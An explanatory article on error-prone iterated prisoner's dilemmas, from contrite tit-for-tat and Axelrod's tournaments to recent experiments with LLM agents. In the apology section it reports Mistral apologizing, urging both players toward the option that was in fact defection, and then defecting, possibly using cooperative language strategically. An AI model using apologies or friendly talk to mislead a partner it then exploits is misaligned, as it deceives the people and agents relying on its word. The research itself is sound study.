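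| Round | A plays | B plays | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | good | good | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D (error) | C | bad | good | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | C | D | good | good | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | C | C | good | good | 3 | 3 |

A's accidental defection puts A in bad standing. In round 4, B retaliates and stays in good standing, while A cooperates and returns to good standing. A strict tit-for-tat player would defect in round 5 in response to B's retaliation, but here both players are in good standing, so both cooperate. If A defected by mistake again in round 4, A would stay in bad standing and have to accept retaliation for another round.

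Each player gets 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6, so the pair loses 2 points per error, compared with 5 for win-stay lose-shift and an average of 3 for generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. At a 1% error rate, contrite tit-for-tat averages 2.98 in self-play.

This speed does not make contrite tit-for-tat easier to exploit than strict tit-for-tat. Deliberate and accidental defections affect standing in the same way, so players need not judge each other's intentions. A contrite player lets a defection go unpunished only when it is justified retaliation. A partner who defects every other round averages 2.5 points, and a constant defector soon averages about 1, the same as against strict tit-for-tat.

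Unconditional cooperators also score slightly lower than contrite tit-for-tat players, because they never retaliate and so miss the 5 points a player gets when a partner accepts retaliation. They average about 2.96 points in a contrite population with a 1% error rate. Boerlijst and colleagues report that Sugden proved that any departure from contrite tit-for-tat lowers a player's score in such a population when mistakes are possible but rare.

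Contrite tit-for-tat requires a record of each player's standing. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that remembering a fixed number of moves cannot replace this record. In a long series of alternating defections, only the player who started it is in bad standing, and the series may have started earlier than the players remember.

Axelrod saw the value of contrition in a demonstration he organized at a conference in 1988. Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet specialist in nuclear strategy, played nine rounds against Catherine Kelleher, an American professor who had worked on the White House security staff. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong, and the players learned only about their own errors. Kelleher defected once by accident and five times on purpose because she expected Blagovolin to forgive her, and he did attribute most of her defections to error. She scored 25 points and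 he scored 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had used contrite tit-for-tat and made errors in the same rounds, Kelleher would have scored 27 and Blagovolin 22.

### When the players disagree about who is at fault

Contrite tit-for-tat works only if both players agree about their standing. They agree after an implementation error, because both saw the move, but they may disagree after a perception error. In the next match, both players cooperate in round 3, but A misreads B's move as a defection.

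| Round | A plays | B plays | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | B is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 4 | D | C | Both are in good standing | A is in bad standing |
| 5 | C | D | B is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 6 | D | C | Both are in good standing | A is in bad standing |

A defects in round 4, believing that B deserves it. B saw no offence, so it treats the defection as unprovoked and retaliates in round 5. A thought the matter was settled, so it now sees another unprovoked defection. Neither player becomes contrite, because each believes that the other is at fault. The players alternate defections as in an ordinary echo and average 2.5 points until another error interrupts the pattern.

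Win-stay lose-shift also corrects this type of error, and the players don't need to agree about who defected first. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 3, A believes its own cooperation earned nothing and defects in round 4, while B still cooperates. The match then continues as it would after an accidental defection, with both defecting in round 5 and both cooperating in round 6.

Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant called Prudent Pavlov, in which an error leads to two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. It recovers from both kinds of error. A constant defector exploits it only every third round and averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33 points, so the standard payoffs no longer lie on the boundary where constant defection earns as much as mutual cooperation. However, Prudent Pavlov recovers more slowly, which reduces its average in self-play to about 2.91 points at a 1% rate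 of implementation errors.

### Wu and Axelrod's tournament

Axelrod wrote that Nowak and Sigmund's paper made him "feel a little protective of tit for tat", so he and Jianzhong Wu, a game theorist, tested win-stay lose-shift against the 63 programs from his second tournament. They kept the original match lengths and gave each intended move a 1% chance of being switched to its opposite. They averaged the scores over 20 repetitions.

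They also tested contrite tit-for-tat, along with generous versions of tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The generous versions cooperated 10% of the time when they would otherwise have defected. Generous tit-for-tat scored higher than all 63 original programs, and contrite tit-for-tat scored higher than all but five of them. Win-stay lose-shift scored lower than 55 of them, and its generous version scored lower than 48.

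The partners these rules met explain much of the difference. The table gives long-run average points per round when implementation errors are very rare.

| Strategy | Against itself | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
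| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.56 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Win-stay lose-shift does well against itself and unconditional cooperators, but badly against strict reciprocators and defectors. Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors, and few of those programs would respond to an error as win-stay lose-shift does. Generous tit-for-tat can end an echo whichever player caused it. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from its own errors, but an echo follows if a strict tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake. Because of this, it did slightly worse than generous tit-for-tat at low error rates, although it did slightly better at rates above 1%.

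Wu and Axelrod then let each rule's share of the population grow or shrink according to its score, starting with equal shares for the 63 programs and the four new rules. Both versions of win-stay lose-shift fell below one millionth of the population within 100 generations. Generous tit-for-tat did well at first but then faded. Contrite tit-for-tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000. As rules that coped badly with errors disappeared, more of the remaining partners could correct their own mistakes, so there was less need to forgive those mistakes.

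Wu and Axelrod concluded that win-stay lose-shift was "not robust", but this does not contradict Nowak and Sigmund's result, because the rule faced different competitors in the two studies. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, the rule could appear at any time, including when tit-for-tat had just eliminated the defectors. A win-stay lose-shift player among tit-for-tat players earns the same 2.25 points as they do, and more whenever it meets another of its kind, so the rule can spread from small numbers. In Wu and Axelrod's simulation, it started as one rule among 67, seldom met itself, and had nearly disappeared before its high scores against itself could help it spread. Wu and Axelrod also tested the pure rule, which constant defectors can profit from exploiting at the standard payoffs, whereas Nowak and Sigmund's population could evolve the altered version that resists them.

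Nowak and Sigmund's strategies also did not track standing, so contrite tit-for-tat was not among them. When Boerlijst and colleagues allowed strategies to use standing, contrite tit-for-tat usually won. They ran 100 simulations at each of two values of T, all starting from constant defection with a 0.1% rate of implementation errors. With T = 3.5, which favors win-stay lose-shift, 71 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives and 20 with win-stay lose-shift or close relatives. With T = 5.5, the figures were 79 and none. Neither these simulations nor Wu and Axelrod's tournament included perception errors, which contrite tit-for-tat cannot correct.

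## Experiments with AI agents that make mistakes

People wrote the programs in Wu and Axelrod's tournament, and Wolfe and Plotkin's learners adjusted only two numbers. Many newer AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These agents read a description of a situation and write a reply, and some already negotiate and make decisions for their users. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cooperative AI as the field that studies how AI agents can cooperate when their interests only partly overlap.

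### What counts as noise for a language model

As with any other player, researchers can introduce implementation errors into a language model's play by flipping some of its moves. Even without these errors, the same model can respond differently to the same history, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A model may also get the payoffs wrong, or write a reply that the software running the game cannot interpret.

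This irregular play is noise only when the move differs from the intended one, which researchers cannot observe directly. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead compared models' moves with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games, with each model facing a copy of itself. The researchers found the rule that best matched each player's moves and counted the rounds that departed from it.

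The average number of rounds with departures ranged from 0.27 in ten, for Qwen3 235B with the smallest payoffs, to 2.19 in ten, for GPT-5.4 Nano with the largest. Averaged across the smallest and largest payoffs, departures occurred in about 6% of rounds for Grok 4.20, 7% for Qwen3 and 21% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

These figures can include deliberate choices and leave out mistakes, so they are not error rates. A model that deliberately follows some other rule will depart from all four without making a mistake. Forgiving a defection at random, as generous tit-for-tat does, could count as a departure. So could a planned defection in the last round, which made sense because the players knew when the game would end. A mistake can also go uncounted if it makes a different rule the closest match.

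The departures also varied with the size of the payoffs. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by constants between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the game strategically the same. Between the smallest and largest payoffs, departures roughly quadrupled for Qwen3 and fell by more than half for Grok. A fixed tendency to slip would not produce such changes.

Few of the players closely followed tit-for-tat. In four of the five models, a partner's cooperation made the model more likely to cooperate in the next round, but in all five the model's own previous move had a stronger influence. Agents like these could repeat an accidental defection for several rounds, though they may not produce the regular alternation of a retaliation echo.

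### Strategies written as programs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move during the game. Earlier research had found that models choosing move by move could fail to detect that an opponent was copying them. Written strategies also make errors easier to define, because the program specifies an intended move that the researchers can flip.

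The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every type of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. A second type also had the model criticize and rewrite its strategy. A third described a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and then asked the model to adapt its strategy to the game. ChatGPT-4o turned all the strategies into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the matches with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

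Most of the cooperative and neutral programs cooperated first and then played roughly like tit-for-tat. The table gives the average points per round when cooperative programs written by the same model played each other.

| Model and prompt | Without errors | With 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, real-world framing | 2.82 | 2.74 |
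| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world framing | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even two players who always try to cooperate will sometimes defect by accident. The classical strategies show how much more is lost through the players' reactions. Their long-run averages in self-play at a 10% error rate are:

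| Strategy | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.74 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 |
| Always cooperates | 2.89 |

No pair can average more than 2.89 points at this error rate. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs lost 0.38 points to errors, of which 0.11 was unavoidable. They scored close to win-stay lose-shift with that prompt and matched generous tit-for-tat with the real-world framing. The programs did not necessarily follow those rules, because each score is an average over matches among 25 different programs.

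Claude's programs lost 0.92 points with the default prompt and scored below strict tit-for-tat. Mutual defection must have been somewhat less common than Willis and colleagues inferred, which was about half of all rounds. With 10% of moves flipped, the two players' moves differ in between 18% and 82% of rounds, depending on how often they intend the same move. An average of 2.07 points therefore means that both players defected in 26% to 42% of rounds. The figure for strict tit-for-tat is 25%, so Claude's programs did more than return each defection once.

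One possible reason is that Claude's strategies often compared their own total score with the opponent's, while ChatGPT-4o's did not. Errors can put one of two cooperative players behind by chance. A program that retaliates whenever it is behind may then keep punishing its partner for errors made much earlier.

Willis and colleagues suggest that the real-world framing helped Claude allow for accidental defections. With errors, the framing raised the score of Claude's cooperative programs from 2.07 to 2.51. It also seems to have changed the programs in other ways, because they scored only 2.64 without errors. They cooperated less even when no errors occurred, which may partly explain why errors lowered their score so little.

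### Errors and the spread of aggressive strategies

Willis and colleagues also tested which attitude would take over a population, using a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size. Each of twelve players had one of the three attitudes and played every match with a randomly chosen program that had that attitude. After everyone had played everyone else, the researchers selected one player to copy, with higher total scores improving a player's chances, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. They repeated these steps until all twelve players had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, a population that began with four players of each attitude would end up all aggressive a third of the time.

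More of these balanced populations became aggressive when agents made errors. For Claude with the default prompt, the share rose from 4% to 15% of 100 runs, and with the self-critique prompt it rose from 16% to 37%. For ChatGPT-4o with the default prompt, it rose only from 14% to 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs for each combination of model, prompt and starting population. The share of balanced populations that became aggressive rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt:

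| Model | Default prompt | Real-world framing | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 5% → 28% | 23% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 24% → 40% | 21% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 19% → 36% | 27% → 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 12% → 31% | 4% → 25% |

Willis and colleagues proposed that errors make aggression harder to detect. Without errors, a defection after a long run of cooperation must be deliberate, but with errors it might be an accident, so an opponent has less reason to retaliate. An aggressive program could then defect occasionally without provoking retaliation.

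Another explanation is that errors reduce what cooperative players earn from each other, so aggressive players fall less far behind. The results fit this explanation well. Across the twelve combinations, aggressive outcomes rose from an average of 13% to 29%, below the 33% expected if attitude made no difference. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, the average rose from 42% to 65%, just below the 67% expected by chance. In most cases, errors removed much of the disadvantage of aggression without making it an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the real-world framing was a clear exception, with 40% aggressive outcomes from a balanced start.

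Zúñiga Bolívar used separate "noise-aware" sets of programs for the matches with errors, so the increases reflect both the errors and how the models planned for them.

### Whether newer models cope better

Zúñiga Bolívar measured sensitivity to noise by how much errors reduced the share of balanced populations that became cooperative. That share fell by an average of about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study. This does not clearly show progress, because the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4), mainly because the older figure comes from only 100 runs per condition. Zúñiga Bolívar did not rerun the older model under the new conditions. The studies also used different models to turn the strategies into programs. ChatGPT-4o converted all of them in the first study, and each company's own model converted its strategies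 in the second.

The OpenAI models showed the opposite trend, with an average fall of 6 points for ChatGPT-4o and 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Neutral programs behaved much like cooperative ones, so a shift from cooperative to neutral outcomes does not necessarily mean less cooperation. If we count the rise in aggressive outcomes instead, the newer Claude model looks more sensitive to errors than the older one, with an average rise of 17 points compared with 12. These comparisons are uncertain for the same reasons, and they are not good evidence that newer models cope better with errors.

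### Apologies and compensation

Contrite tit-for-tat ends an echo quickly when both players agree about who was at fault. Language models can talk to each other, so they might reach that agreement through an apology. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) paired each of four models with a copy of itself and examined what the models did after apologizing.

The researchers told both agents how a round had ended, for instance that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each agent decided whether to apologize and could write a message of up to 30 words. Each then saw the other's decision and chose its next move. The experiment produced 8,640 records of such exchanges. In 480 of them, an agent that apologized could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other agent's penalty points.

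The table covers the 30 cases per model in which one agent had defected against a cooperator and could offer compensation.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini always returned to mutual cooperation after a compensated apology, while Claude and Mistral rarely did. Compensation may not have caused the return to cooperation, because the agents themselves decided when to offer it. Claude did better without compensation, with both agents cooperating after 9 of its 16 uncompensated apologies.

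One further move by each agent is not enough to tell whether an echo will end. After all 22 of Gemini's uncompensated apologies, the agent that had defected cooperated, but its partner defected after 18 of them. Two strict tit-for-tat players would make these same moves in the round after an accidental defection, and so would two contrite ones. They differ one round later, when a strict player that had defected first would retaliate and a contrite one would accept the punishment. Ufeoshi and colleagues ended each exchange before that round. For the same reason, the 29 successful cases for GPT-5.5 show that cooperation resumed, but not that it would have survived another defection.

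The agents also had no reason to see the defection as an accident, because the prompt told them which options they had chosen. The experiment therefore tested how models respond to an apparently deliberate defection, which may be harder to forgive than an error.

Some exchanges contained a different type of mistake. The game labeled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. In the trials with compensation, it apologized 10 times after mutual cooperation, and both agents then defected every time. Mistral apologized in all 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it, encouraged both sides to choose Option A, and then defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the payoffs or were using cooperative language strategically. If they had misunderstood, forgiveness would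 help little, because an agent that mixes up the options will keep making the same mistake.

### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared reciprocity with arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. They tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximize its own points.

With a contract, the players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that player 3 points. With the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. This makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. A player who defects by accident against a cooperator earns 1 point less than by cooperating, while the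 other player still gets 3 and has no need to retaliate.

A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for any player who delegates to it. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 3 points by also delegating and at most 1 by refusing. In the experiment, the models themselves proposed contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

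Tewolde and colleagues scored the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-performing models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no arrangement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first column of scores gives all six models equal weight. The second comes from a simulated population in which models that scored well became more common. In that population, contracts and mediators had almost no advantage over repeated play, so their advantage in the first column depended largely on which models were present.

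The main experiments did not include added errors. GPT-4o sometimes chose at random even after recognizing that one action was better, but the researchers did not measure the effect separately. Repeated games lasted only five rounds on average, which left little time for repeated retaliation to do damage. The results therefore do not show how much better contracts and mediators would do than reciprocity when agents make mistakes. If the system enforcing a contract could misread a move, it might also charge a player who had cooperated.
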